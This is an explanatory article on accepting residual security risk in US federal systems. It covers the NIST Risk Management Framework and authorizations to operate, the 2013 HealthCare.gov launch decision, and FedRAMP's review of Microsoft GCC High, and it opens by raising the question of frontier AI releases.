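# Accepting residual security risk: authorization to operate, quantitative risk analysis, and frontier AI

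## What is residual risk, and what does it mean to accept it?

Risk acceptance, in computer security, is the decision to operate a system with a known risk instead of reducing that risk, avoiding it or passing it to someone else. Most organizations do this, because most working systems have known weaknesses that have not been repaired. In the United States government, a senior official must formally accept the remaining risk by signing an authorization to operate (ATO) before a federal system runs. Some organizations also estimate that risk numerically, often with Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a model that expresses risk as the probable frequency and size of future loss. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, face a similar decision when they release a model whose dangers their tests cannot rule out. It is an open question whether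 an approval process designed for payroll systems and databases would suit that decision.

### The parts of a risk

Suppose a medical clinic keeps its appointments on a server that holds the names, phone numbers and reasons for visit of 8,000 patients. Receptionists log in to it over the internet, some from home. In March the server's software vendor publishes a patch for a serious flaw, but the patch breaks the link to the laboratory that sends back test results. The laboratory does not expect to fix the link before September, so the clinic leaves the server unpatched.

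The records and the booking service are *assets*, things the clinic depends on. The flaw is a *vulnerability*, a weakness that could allow harm. The *threat* here is a criminal group that scans the internet for servers with this flaw, copies the data and locks the machine until the owner pays. A flood or a careless employee can also be a threat. *Likelihood* is the chance that the harm happens within a given period, and *impact* is the damage if it does.

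Official definitions of risk combine those last two. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets information policy for federal agencies. Its *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource* (2016), better known as Circular A-130, describes risk as typically a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely the event is. The Department of Defense's *DoD Information Technology Security Certification and Accreditation Process (DITSCAP)* (1997) splits likelihood into the chance that the threat occurs and the chance that it does harm if it occurs. The split is useful to the clinic, which can do nothing about the scanning but can make a scan less likely to end in a break-in.

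A *control* is a technical or organizational measure that reduces a risk. The clinic adopts two. Staff may now reach the server only through a private encrypted connection, and every night someone copies the records to a disk that stays unplugged from the network. Before these controls, anyone with a scanning tool could have broken in. Now an attacker must first steal a receptionist's password or infect a laptop. The risk that remains after the controls is the *residual risk*. If an attack locked the server, the clinic would lose perhaps a day of work, because it has the backup. An attack that copies the records is less likely than before, but it would hurt the patients just as much, since a backup can't make stolen records private again.

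OMB recognizes five responses to a risk: accepting, avoiding, mitigating, sharing and transferring it. Sharing and transferring are similar enough to treat together.

- The clinic could *reduce* (mitigate) the risk further by installing the patch now and sending a courier for the test results.
- It could *avoid* the risk by switching the server off and going back to a paper diary.
- It could *transfer* part of the risk by buying insurance, which would repay some of the clinic's costs and do little for a patient whose diagnosis is on sale. Outsourcing has a similar limit. Under OMB's policy, an agency that hires a service provider keeps the ultimate responsibility for compliance.
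- It could *accept* the risk and carry on until September.

An organization can combine these responses, but nearly every combination leaves some risk to accept. Even the patch removes only the flaw that the software company has found. Switching the server off ends the risk from the server but creates another, because receptionists using a paper diary may lose track of somebody who needs to see a doctor.

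### Formal and tacit acceptance

In formal acceptance, a named person with authority over the system states in writing which risk the organization will run, on what conditions, and until what date. The clinic's manager might sign a statement that the server will run without the patch until 30 September, provided that staff use only the private connection and someone tests the backup every month. Under the statement, the acceptance would end immediately if criminals started breaking into other clinics through the same kind of connection.

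Risk can also be accepted tacitly, with nothing in writing. A technician sees the patch, discovers that it breaks the laboratory link, and puts off installing it. The manager never hears about it, and September passes with the server still unpatched. The server is at least as exposed as it would be if the manager had signed off on the risk, and probably more so, because nobody asked whether receptionists should still be logging in over the open internet.

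The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Computer Security Certification and Accreditation* (1983), an early federal guide to the subject, describes how organizations drift into this position. It observes that people around every application already know many of its flaws but may have neither the authority nor the resources to correct them. Once a system has run for years with no sign that anyone has exploited a flaw, it becomes hard to justify spending money to fix even a major one. The guideline allows that a clean record is sometimes real evidence of a small threat, but adds that exploitation may be going on unseen or may still come, and that with many flaws a single occurrence could be disastrous.

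The bureau's remedy was a signed statement, for which it printed a model. The signatories declare that they have examined the findings of a security evaluation and that, "weighing the remaining residual risks against operational requirement", they authorize the application to operate. The model has spaces for restrictions, corrective actions, signatures and dates. In their report, the evaluators propose which major weaknesses to leave and which to correct, but the official decides. The official also chooses the restrictions, and might keep sensitive data off the system, remove an especially weak function, end access by telephone line, or approve only a trial period.

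A manager given such a statement has to sign it or refuse, whereas a technician can postpone a patch indefinitely without ever choosing to leave the server exposed. The statement also assigns responsibility to the signatory, which the bureau thought might otherwise have stayed implicit. Federal managers could be personally liable for security failures where privacy was at stake, and the bureau advised signatories to ask their agency's lawyers how far that liability went. It also insisted that the signatory control the resources to fix what is wrong, because an official without them "cannot realistically take responsibility" for the decision. The agency keeps the statement as an official record, so after a break-in an investigator can compare what the official knew and required with what the staff did.

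Accepting the risk does not make the server harder to break into. The private connection does, and if the manager made it a condition of signing, the condition reduced the risk, not the signature. The bureau said the true benefits come from the checks, awareness and management control that the whole process brings, not from the statement itself.

The bureau's further claim that the statement shows due care is less convincing, because a signature looks the same whether the evaluation was careless or thorough. The bureau also did not discuss the danger that signing can reduce the pressure to make a repair. Once an overdue repair is recorded as an accepted risk, people stop asking about it. The main protection against this is a review date, which works only if somebody is prepared to refuse to renew the acceptance when the date arrives.

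### Why US law asks for proportion

Congress requires federal agencies to protect their systems in proportion to risk, rather than to run only systems without known flaws. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), the head of each agency must provide protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that would result if someone accessed, disclosed, altered, disrupted or destroyed information or systems without authorization. The same section of the U.S. Code, *Federal agency responsibilities*, requires agencies to reduce risks cost-effectively "to an acceptable level" and to test their controls at least once a year.

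The standard is older than the 2014 act. Congress used the same language in the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, as printed in the U.S. Code (2008). OMB defined adequate security in nearly identical terms in its 2000 edition of Circular A-130, excerpted in InterPARES Trust's *OMB A-130 2000*. Agencies need not apply the circular to their national security systems, but a separate section of the U.S. Code, *National security systems*, gives the heads of agencies that run such systems the same proportional duty.

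The case for proportion rests partly on the limits of what anyone can know about a system's security. The National Bureau of Standards described computer security as relative, not an absolute state to achieve, and described the technical evaluation of a system as a judgment, expressly not a guarantee. If that is right, nobody could ever show compliance with a law that demanded flawless systems. The bureau also cited estimates that changing a system in operation costs at least thirty times as much as making the same change during development, so perfecting older systems would use up the budget for protecting everything else. And the public needs the services. The bureau thought it unrealistic to recommend that an agency shut down a critical application because of one flaw after years of running it. It preferred added precautions and a plan for a better version. The clinic is in the same position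 on a smaller scale.

Proportionate protection is also stronger where more is at stake. A server holding 8,000 people's diagnoses needs more protection than one holding the clinic's holiday rota, even if both have the same flaw.

The weak point of the standard is the word "acceptable", for which the statute sets no figure. OMB refers agencies to their own risk tolerance, the level of risk an organization has decided in advance that it is willing to take. If an agency has never defined its tolerance precisely, an acceptable risk is in practice whatever the responsible official is willing to accept.

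Because this puts a good deal of weight on the official, OMB Circular A-130 requires each agency to designate senior federal officials to authorize its systems. The agency must complete the authorization before a system becomes operational, based on an "explicit acceptance" of the risk to the agency's operations and assets, to individuals, to other organizations and to the nation. For federal systems, tacit acceptance therefore breaches policy. These risks extend well beyond the agency, so the official accepts them on behalf of many people who have no part in the decision, much as the clinic's manager does for the patients.

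OMB's circular limits the official's discretion by making some measures mandatory. Agencies must keep software patches current, require more than a password from employees who log in, and prohibit components that their makers no longer support. They must also encrypt information of moderate or high impact unless encryption is technically infeasible or would demonstrably harm the agency's work. In that case, the authorizing official must accept the risk and the agency's chief information officer must approve. The circular states no such exception for patching. If the clinic belonged to a federal agency, its manager's page would therefore be hard to reconcile with the circular, however carefully the manager had weighed the risk.

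### From accreditation to the Risk Management Framework

Federal officials were signing off on computer risk long before FISMA, through a process called *certification and accreditation*. The National Bureau of Standards defined both terms in its *Glossary for Computer Systems Security* (1976). Certification is the technical evaluation of how far a system meets its security requirements, and accreditation is management's approval to operate the system, which draws on that evaluation. In 1978 OMB required certification at least every three years, and the bureau's 1983 guideline gave civilian and military agencies a procedure for both steps.

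The guideline already contained much of what agencies do now. It assigned decisions about more sensitive applications to more senior officials. Agencies were to repeat the process every three years, and sooner if a system or its requirements changed, a serious violation occurred, or an audit cast doubt on the earlier findings. *NSTISSI 1000*, an instruction for national security systems, divides the work in the same way. An executive who understands the mission and the budget determines the acceptable level of residual risk, and a certifier, who should be independent of the system's developers, provides the technical judgment.

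The armed forces had their own rules. The Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems (AISs)* (1988) replaced a 1972 directive, and on 30 December 1997 the department issued DITSCAP to standardize how its components carried out that policy. DITSCAP had four phases, in which the parties agreed on the system's mission, threats and security requirements, verified the system against those requirements during development, tested the finished system in its setting and sought approval to operate it, and then monitored it to keep the residual risk acceptable. The approving official formally assumed responsibility for running the system "at an acceptable level of risk".

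Interim guidance from the Department of Defense (2006), dated 6 July, cancelled DITSCAP and replaced it with the DoD Information Assurance Certification and Accreditation Process (DIACAP). A later Department of Defense instruction made DIACAP permanent and cancelled the interim guidance. The government had already withdrawn the civilian guideline, from the National Bureau of Standards, on 8 February 2005.

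By then civilian, military and intelligence agencies were each accrediting systems under their own rules, and they did not readily accept one another's approvals. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the bureau's successor, worked with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on a common process. They published it in February 2010 as NIST's *Guide for Applying the Risk Management Framework to Federal Information Systems*. It had six steps: categorize the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorize the system, and monitor the controls. The terms *assessment* and *authorization* replaced the old pair. The larger change was that NIST wanted continuous monitoring to keep an authorization current, whereas earlier practice had relied on a new review every few years. OMB (2016) similarly described its revision of Circular A-130 as a move away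 from compliance exercises and toward a continuous, risk-based program.

The current version, NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), superseded the 2010 guide on 20 December 2018. It extends the process to privacy and supplier risks and adds a preparatory step, for a total of seven steps. OMB requires federal agencies to use it. A senior official still accepts the residual risk after the controls are assessed and before they are monitored.

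## How does a US federal official authorize a system to operate?

By the time a system reaches the authorizing official, other people have judged how sensitive its data is, chosen and built its controls, and tested them. NIST arranges this work in the seven steps of the Risk Management Framework (RMF). For example, suppose an agency is building a website where boat owners apply for fishing permits. The site will publish the fishing rules and store the names, addresses and bank details of 40,000 applicants.

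### Before the decision

Much of the *prepare* step happens before anyone proposes the permit site. The agency assesses agency-wide risks, decides how it will monitor its controls, and identifies its *common controls*, which protect many systems. Examples are guards at the data center and security training for staff. The permit site can inherit both, so its *system owner*, the manager responsible for building and running it, does not have to describe them again.

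Next the agency *categorizes* the site under a federal standard, FIPS 199, which has three objectives: confidentiality (keeping data from people who should not see it), integrity (keeping it accurate) and availability (keeping the service running). For each type of information, the agency rates the harm that a failure of each objective could do as low, moderate or high. The system then takes the highest rating among its types of information, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, explains in *Healthcare.Gov* (2014). The ratings for the permit site might look like this:

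| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' personal and bank details | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Published fishing rules | Low | Low | Low |
| Permit site as a whole | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

The site is a moderate-impact system because the highest rating in the bottom row, known as the high-water mark, sets the category of the whole site. The bank details raise the requirements even for pages that only display fishing rules. NIST lets an agency divide a complex system into subsystems and fit the controls to each one, but this does not lower the category of the whole system.

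In the *select* step, the agency uses the system's category to choose a baseline, which is a standard list of controls. NIST publishes one baseline for each impact level, and the agency tailors it to the system. Each control is common, specific to the system, or a hybrid of the two. For example, the log-in page for boat owners needs its own controls, while a plan for recovering from an outage might combine an agency-wide procedure with instructions for this site.

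The authorizing official's first decision comes well before the final signature. The official, or a designated representative, reviews the security and privacy plans and either approves them or sends them back. Approval means agreeing to the set of controls and the plan for building them. The official also approves how often, at a minimum, staff must check each control once the system is running. A serious review lets the official reject a weak design while it is still easy to change.

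In the *implement* step, the developers build the controls and record any differences from the plan. In the *assess* step, an assessor tests whether each control is in place, works as intended and gives the protection it should. Suppose the assessor finds three deficiencies in the permit site: former employees still have working accounts, the site keeps its activity logs for a month instead of the planned year, and the backup server is in the same flood zone as the main one.

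The system owner closes the old accounts the same day. The assessor checks the repair and adds the result to the report, leaving the original finding in place. Storing logs for longer requires a purchase that will take five months, so the system owner enters it in the plan of action and milestones (POA&M), the dated list of known weaknesses and promised repairs. The entry lists the tasks, resources, milestones and completion dates, and includes a recommendation on whether to finish the work before or after authorization. Boat owners could apply on paper for a few weeks after a flood, so the agency expects to lose less in a flood than it would cost to move the backup server. The system owner therefore proposes that the authorizing official accept that risk.

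NIST does not require an entry in the plan of action and milestones (POA&M) for a deficiency that the authorizing official accepts. The deficiency stays in the assessment report, and the agency monitors it for changes in the threat, the likelihood or the possible damage. This limits the POA&M to repairs that somebody intends to make, but a manager who reads only the POA&M will not learn about accepted deficiencies, such as a system's location in a flood zone.

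### The five tasks of the authorize step

NIST divides the authorize step into five tasks, R-1 to R-5. In R-1, the system owner assembles and submits the authorization package, which contains an executive summary, the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports and the POA&M. The authorizing official can require other documents, such as a plan for emergencies or for managing suppliers. Because the permit site handles personal data, the agency's senior privacy official must review the package before the authorizing official makes a decision.

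In R-2, the authorizing official determines the risk. The official analyzes the package with the agency's senior security officer and, for a system like this one, the privacy official, and may also question the assessor and the system owner. The *risk executive*, a person or group that oversees risk across the agency, can add information about the agency's risk tolerance, its priorities and how its systems depend on one another. For example, if the permit site shares a log-in service with a database of fisheries investigations, a break-in at the site might spread to the database. People who work only on permits could easily underrate that danger.

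In R-3 the official chooses a response to each risk. For the permit site, the official might accept the flood risk and postpone the longer log storage, provided that staff copy the logs to separate storage every week until then. If the official instead orders a repair before launch, the assessor retests the repaired control and the system owner updates the plans. NIST expects agencies to spend more on the greater risks.

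In task R-4, the official consults the risk executive once more, weighs security and privacy against the agency's need for the system, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. NIST gives no formula for weighing harm to the agency against harm to people outside it, so two conscientious officials could read the same package and reach different decisions.

In task R-5, the official reports the decision, and any serious weaknesses, to designated officials elsewhere in the agency. The task applies where the agency head has delegated authorization, as heads of large agencies must. The reporting is meant to let someone see the individual decisions together. Otherwise, ten officials might each accept a modest risk from the same log-in service without noticing that these add up to a large risk for the agency.

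### Why nobody else may sign

An agency head may appoint authorizing officials, but an authorizing official cannot delegate the acceptance of risk. The official's designated representative may do all the other work, including the analysis. The system owner cannot be the authorizing official, because NIST (2021) regards that as a conflict of interest. The owner usually wants the system to run, and could otherwise approve their own work.

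NIST says the purpose of the authorization step is accountability. Under the control that requires authorization, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, authorizing officials either oversee the budget for a system or are responsible for the work it supports. They must also be federal employees, because authorization is a federal responsibility. If a technician signed instead, they would lack the control over resources that the National Bureau of Standards insisted on in 1983, and the official could later claim not to have known about the risks.

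The rule ensures that someone is responsible, but not that they are well informed. An official with dozens of systems may read only the executive summary and so depend on whoever wrote it. NIST also allows a *joint authorization*, in which several officials from one or more organizations share responsibility and accept the risk together. The authorization lasts only as long as all of them agree.

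### What the official signs

The decision document contains the decision, the terms and conditions, the date the authorization ends, and any events that would trigger an earlier review. The terms might limit the number of users, restrict the hours of use, or require extra monitoring. The system owner must acknowledge and implement the terms, and the authorizing official must keep checking that the owner complies.

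*Authorization to Operate / Attestation of Security Assessment*, from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), provides a template of about a page. The official confirms having reviewed the security assessment results and determined that the risk to "agency operations, assets, or individuals" is acceptable, then attests to the results and grants the authorization. Under the terms, the weaknesses go into the agency's central record and the plan of action and milestones (POA&M), with updates at least quarterly. The official also promises that the risks will be "mitigated and/or resolved in a timely manner". The authorization lasts three years, and both the authorizing official and the system owner sign it.

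An investigator could tell from the completed template who accepted the risk, when, and on the basis of which assessment, but not what the official thought the risk was. The standard wording includes no specific weaknesses, no estimate of loss and no reason why the system's benefits justify the risk. It also omits the risk to other organizations and to the nation, both of which OMB tells officials to consider.

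If the official finds the risk unacceptable and it cannot be reduced immediately, the official must deny the authorization. A new system then cannot start operating, and an existing one must stop. The official or the representative then works with the system owner to revise the POA&M. The official can also rescind an earlier authorization if the risk has grown too much or the system owner has broken the terms.

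### Reusing and renewing an authorization

Agencies often want to use a system that another agency has already authorized. A second agency that wanted to take applications through the permit site could issue an *authorization to use* based on the first agency's package, without repeating the whole assessment. According to NIST, the first agency accepts the risk of the system when it issues the authorization to operate (ATO), and the second agency accepts the risk of putting its own information there when it issues the authorization to use.

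The second agency's official has the same responsibility as any other authorizing official. The official must review the package and consider how old the results are, how sensitive the new information is and how the agency will connect the site to its own systems. If the controls look inadequate, the second agency can ask for more or add its own. The document is shorter than an ATO because it needs only a statement of risk acceptance and any triggers for review, with no end date. The second agency depends on the first to keep reporting changes and incidents. FedRAMP, the government's program for reviewing cloud services, relies on this kind of reuse.

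NIST also provides for a *common control authorization*, which covers shared protections such as the guards, and a *type authorization*, which covers identical copies of one system at many sites. Under a type authorization, the official at each site still has to accept the risk of installing a copy there.

An ordinary ATO expires. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the HealthCare.gov insurance website, usually grants one for three years. Under CMS rules, a system must be reassessed and reauthorized sooner if there is a major change, such as new hardware or software, a change in the data it collects, or a breach in which outsiders reach sensitive data. Every year, the system owner must also arrange control assessments, penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in) and recertification.

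With an ongoing authorization, the fixed end date disappears, and the last RMF step, *monitor*, keeps the decision current. NIST sets two conditions:

- The system must already have an initial authorization that rests on a complete review from scratch.
- The agency must have a monitoring program that checks the controls rigorously enough and at the required frequencies.

When a system meets both conditions, the authorizing official signs a new decision that replaces the end date with a schedule of reviews. Certain events also require an immediate review, including a new threat, a significant change to the system or the arrival of a new authorizing official. A new official must personally accept the risk by signing a new or updated decision. If an event raises the risk above what the agency tolerates, the official may order reauthorization of the whole system or only the affected part.

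For moderate- and high-impact systems, someone who meets the agency's independence requirements must produce and analyze the monitoring information. NIST considers the change impractical without substantial automation and suggests agencies start with low-impact systems and learn from them.

A system and its attackers can change a great deal in three years, so regular reviews have an advantage over a signature that lasts that long. But NIST lets each agency decide how formally the official must acknowledge that the risk is still acceptable. A careful official can use a review to make a better-informed decision than the original one, but a busy official could just click a button on a dashboard, which would be hard to distinguish from the tacit acceptance that the process is meant to prevent.

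### HealthCare.gov

In September 2013, CMS authorized the launch of HealthCare.gov before its security testing was complete. The site was due to open on 1 October so that people in 34 states could compare and buy health insurance. Its enrollment system was called the Federally Facilitated Marketplace. Applicants would have to enter details such as their income and Social Security numbers.

The public record of the decision comes largely from Republican-led House committees that were hostile to the health insurance law. They chose which passages to read aloud and which interview answers to publish. The main facts are nevertheless consistent with one another, and GAO later confirmed that the security tests were incomplete at launch.

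On 3 September the agency's chief information officer, Tony Trenkle, approved an authorization for the enrollment system. Representative Jeff Duncan read from Trenkle's memo at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cyber Side-Effects* (2014). Trenkle had judged the risk to the agency's information systems "acceptable". According to Duncan, the same memo described the potential risk from malicious macros, harmful code hidden in documents, as "limitless" and listed many security controls as not satisfied. Duncan asked how anybody with a technical background could call that acceptable. The passages show that Trenkle accepted a risk to which his own memo set no upper limit, but it is hard to tell without the full memo how far he had answered each finding.

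Others in the agency disagreed with the launch or knew too little about its risks. Teresa Fryer, the top cybersecurity official at CMS, told the House Oversight Committee that on 20 September she recommended denying the authorization. She was worried about the system's availability and about testing in different environments. When investigators later asked her about a slide that recommended an interim authorization with a plan to reduce the risks, she said that the recommendation was not hers and that she did not know whose it was, according to the committee. Henry Chao, the deputy chief information officer, had recommended granting an authorization. Nextgov's *HealthCare.gov launched with security risks, documents show* (2013) reported that he told investigators nobody had informed him of the security risks beforehand. He called the way the agency granted the authorization "fairly nonstandard".

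The final decision came on 27 September, four days before the launch. CBS News reported that Marilyn Tavenner, the head of CMS, signed a six-month authorization. The Associated Press, in *HealthCare.gov security issues surface* (2013), reported that three senior technical officials had also signed a page of the document. Fryer signed an acknowledgment of the risk that day, but told the investigators she had made clear that she did not agree with the authorization.

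The document told Tavenner that the security assessment was only partly complete and that nobody had tested all the code together in a single environment. Developers were changing the system so quickly that it was not always available or stable enough to test. The untested parts left "a level of uncertainty that can be deemed as a high risk", as quoted by CBS News. Tavenner was accepting this uncertainty, and "high risk" was not an estimate of how likely a break-in was or how much damage it might do.

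The conditions were meant to supply the missing knowledge after the launch. InformationWeek's *HealthCare.gov Faced Security Risks, Feds Were Told* reports that the plan called for a dedicated security team, daily tests, and a full security test within two to three months. These conditions gave the agency a better chance of finding and fixing flaws, but they could do little to protect people who entered their Social Security numbers on the first morning.

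Members of Congress challenged the decision within weeks. Representative Mike Rogers told Kathleen Sebelius, the secretary of health and human services, that her department had accepted a risk "on behalf of every user". Sebelius replied that staff were testing and scanning the system every week and that a permanent authorization would have to wait, according to ABC News' *Memo Warns of 'Security Risks' With Health Exchange* (2013). InformationWeek reported her testimony that nobody had advised her to delay the launch. Fryer's recommendation to deny the authorization had reached the department's senior technology officials, but if Sebelius's testimony was accurate, it had not reached the secretary.

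At the November hearing, Duncan cited a news report that the site had shown a South Carolina man's personal information to a stranger in North Carolina who was shopping for insurance. The cause was an error in the site, not an attack. The case illustrates a kind of harm that applicants, not the signatories, would suffer, but a single press account is not enough to establish whether more testing would have prevented it.

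Nobody outside the department had to approve the decision either. Roberta Stempfley of the Department of Homeland Security told the House Committee on Homeland Security that federal law left such risk decisions to each department, whose leaders could delegate them to lower levels. Her own department did not need to know who the accrediting officials were. The committee's chairman had found only two emails and one phone call between the two departments about the site's security.

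GAO published its audit in September 2014, almost a year after the launch and well after Tavenner's six-month authorization had expired. It found that CMS had launched the site with incomplete security plans, privacy documents and tests, and without a backup site to avoid major disruptions. CMS had fixed some of these problems but not all. The auditors also found that the agency did not always require strong passwords, install patches consistently or restrict the system's access to the internet properly. They blamed the lack of a shared understanding of how the system's security worked among the organizations that built it. The department agreed with GAO's six recommendations but disputed some of the facts behind three of them.

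The authorization process worked partly as its designers intended. The head of the agency learned of the missing tests, she had to set conditions, and there was a record of who had signed. But the security official's objection was not enough to stop or delay the launch, and the six-month limit did not ensure that CMS repaired the weaknesses in time. An official facing a fixed public launch date has a strong reason to find the risk acceptable, and no rule in the process counteracts that pressure.

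The episode also shows the limits of provisional approval. A January 2014 letter to Tavenner, published by Vote Smart (2014), described her decision as an "Interim Authority to Operate". NIST now rules out interim authorizations, though an official may still approve a short period of live testing before every control is in place. NIST suggests limiting the users and functions in such tests. CMS opened HealthCare.gov to the public, and more than 8 million people applied through the federal and state marketplaces in the first six months. CMS has since made its chief information officer the only person who can sign an authorization.

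### Why authorizations take so long

Most complaints about the process are about its slowness, not about hasty approvals like the one for HealthCare.gov. MeriTalk's *OMB NIST push changes to speed ATO approvals across agencies* reported that Tony Brannum of the Department of Agriculture, speaking at a 2026 conference, put the federal average at 210 days per authorization. His department had cut the time to as little as two months in some cases. The average should be read with caution because, in the remarks reported, Brannum did not explain how it was calculated or whether it counts from the start of work on the package or from the day the official receives it.

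Nick Polk, OMB's director of cybersecurity, said many people had told him that nobody involved in an authorization ever says no, "but nobody ever says 'yes'". OMB wanted agencies to decide sooner, so that the system owner could either launch the system or find out what was wrong and start again. An official who neither signs nor refuses avoids both responsibility for a breach and an argument with the people who want the system. Meanwhile the old system, which may have worse flaws than its replacement, stays in use, and nobody has to accept responsibility in writing for the harm the delay causes.

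Victoria Yan Pillitteri of NIST blamed agencies for authorization bottlenecks. She argued that an agency with such a bottleneck has "a cultural problem" and has become a "compliance shop" that tries to complete every item on the list instead of fitting the controls to the risk. She said an official could authorize a system very quickly if there were a pressing need for it.

NIST's written guidance partly supports her. NIST tells agencies to tailor controls, reuse earlier results and concentrate on the most important deficiencies. But culture can't be the whole explanation, because agencies' own procedures also cause delay. CMS requires seven kinds of document in every package, including a contingency plan and the record of an exercise to test it. Technical, business, security and privacy staff all review the package before it goes to the chief information security officer and then to the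 chief information officer. Each review may catch something important, but it also takes time, and an official who skips one will have to explain why if the system is later breached.

An official can authorize a system quickly and still have good evidence if the agency tests controls as developers build them and inherits protections that someone has already assessed. Brannum favored this approach, with shared packages and automated checks replacing months of manual documentation. At HealthCare.gov, by contrast, authorization was quick because it came before the evidence was complete. The average number of days to authorization doesn't distinguish between these cases, so reducing it would not by itself show that the process had improved.

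Polk offered no firm timetable for changing OMB's policy, though he told agencies to expect progress within months. The Defense Department went further in September 2025, when it announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its existing version of the process. In its report *Outpaced*, which draws on the construct and earlier reforms, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubts that reform has addressed the main cause of delay. CSET concluded that the first half of the military's software approval process "remains almost entirely unaddressed", and that this is where new commercial suppliers lose the most time. It also found that reusing existing authorizations had been less useful than intended, so a supplier with approval from one military service may still struggle to sell to another.

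## What happens when one cloud authorization serves many agencies?

When a federal agency rents email or storage from a commercial cloud provider, an authorizing official must accept the risk, as with any other system. At first, each agency vetted providers separately, and ProPublica reported that agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. In 2011 the Obama administration created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) so that many agencies could rely on one review. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the program.

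Suppose the agency with the fishing permit site wants a cloud email service for writing to boat owners. On what FedRAMP calls the agency path, the service goes through five stages:

1. The provider assembles a package that describes the service, its controls and its known weaknesses.
2. The provider hires and pays a third-party assessor, a private firm that FedRAMP recognizes, to test the controls.
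3. A sponsoring agency reviews the package and the assessor's findings, and its authorizing official signs an ATO. The agency can then start using the service.
4. FedRAMP's staff review the package and decide whether to grant a FedRAMP authorization.
5. Other agencies use the same package to decide whether to sign ATOs of their own.

### What each agency still decides

A FedRAMP authorization does not by itself permit any agency to use the service. FedRAMP says in *What's Changing in 2026* that far too many people inside and outside government have mistaken it for a blanket acceptance of risk. FedRAMP's reviewers can check how the provider encrypts stored messages, but they can't know that permit staff will email bank details or that seasonal workers will log in from their own phones. As with any reused authorization, the permit agency must weigh those risks itself. Draft rules that FedRAMP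 (2026) published in May also require the agency to review the provider's configuration guide and choose the relevant security settings.

Congress wrote the program into law in December 2022 through the FedRAMP Authorization Act. Its key provision, in the U.S. Code section *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* (2023), requires agencies to presume that the security assessment and other materials in a FedRAMP package are adequate for use in their own authorizations. Agencies must also use those materials as far as practicable instead of starting again.

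The presumption covers only the evidence, so an official can presume that the tests were sound and still decide that the results show too much risk. The act also leaves agencies responsible for complying with federal security law, and it lets an agency head require more protection where there is a demonstrable need. If an agency finds a package wholly or substantially deficient, the agency head must document the reasons.

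This saves a small agency from spending months testing an email service that somebody has already tested. It also puts the burden of explanation on the agency that doubts the package rather than the one that relies on it. Under the May draft, an agency would have to notify FedRAMP whenever it asked a provider for more material than FedRAMP requires. The presumption will lapse on 23 December 2027, when these sections of the act expire, unless Congress renews them.

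When agencies reuse a cloud authorization, they inherit the faults of the first review as well as its benefits. GAO concluded in an early review that FedRAMP's guidance was not always clear about requirements and responsibilities, and that its monitoring of cloud services' controls was limited. ProPublica reports that GAO also found some agency reviews to be of poor quality at about the time Microsoft's product reached FedRAMP in 2020. FedRAMP had authorized many of the packages from those reviews despite missing details.

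In *Cloud Security* (2024), GAO reported that FedRAMP authorizations had risen by 60 percent between 2019 and 2023, but some agencies were still using unauthorized services. OMB had not fully carried out an earlier recommendation to monitor agencies' use of the program. The cost was also unclear, as the estimates GAO gathered ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, according to FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds*.

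### Microsoft GCC High

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a suite of Microsoft office services, including email, for government data whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm. In March 2026 ProPublica published an investigation of its authorization. ProPublica drew on internal FedRAMP memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of whom spoke anonymously. The Justice Department declined to answer questions, so its reasons are harder to reconstruct than FedRAMP's.

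The Justice Department was the sponsoring agency. Some of its officials had worried about who might gain access to court and law enforcement records in a cloud, because non-US citizens needed a waiver to work on the department's systems. Its technology specialists thought GCC High could meet the department's needs. Microsoft had an outside firm assess the product, and the department did its own evaluation. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the deputy chief information officer, authorized the product and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP's public Marketplace listed it as "in process", which was useful advertising for Microsoft.

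The package reached FedRAMP that April, and reviewers soon noticed that it lacked data-flow diagrams. These show how data moves between servers and where it is encrypted, so that reviewers can look for places where an intruder could read it. Microsoft said that producing them for every service would be too difficult, and the reviewers agreed to start with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy, but according to a former reviewer, it didn't show where data was encrypted and decrypted. FedRAMP supplied a template, but its reviewers never received diagrams they considered sufficient and never moved on to the other services.

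Reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail. Microsoft said in explanation that it runs an unusually broad range of products and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so providers had to guess how much to show. John Bergin, the company's main contact with the program, conceded that something was always missing from Microsoft's diagrams but blamed the lack of a standard. Microsoft also said it had found other ways to share the information and had provided comprehensive documentation throughout. The two positions are partly compatible, since a template is not necessarily a standard, but three years is a long time to go without agreeing on what a diagram of an email system should contain.

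Microsoft's assessors also had doubts, according to a former reviewer. In 2020, Coalfire and its successor, Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to raise such concerns in confidence because it knew they might not want to put them in a report for a paying client.

Kratos disputes this account. It said it would never sign off on a product it could not fully vet, stood by its recommendation of GCC High, and maintained that Microsoft had submitted every required diagram. It did not regard its discussions with FedRAMP as a back channel. FedRAMP, which thought Kratos should press Microsoft harder, put Kratos on a corrective action plan. Kratos disagreed with the plan but gave some assessors more training. Coalfire asked for written questions and then declined to answer them.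 Microsoft said it knew of no private warnings and had always responded to the assessors' requests.

GSA told ProPublica that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. It said an assessor who finds a problem should record it as a formal finding so that the provider can fix it. That is the right procedure, but it doesn't explain why FedRAMP needed to invite confidential warnings. An assessor who reports that a service can't be tested may lose the client to a firm that is easier to satisfy. The private warnings gave FedRAMP information it might not otherwise have had, but other agencies reading the official assessment would not have seen it.

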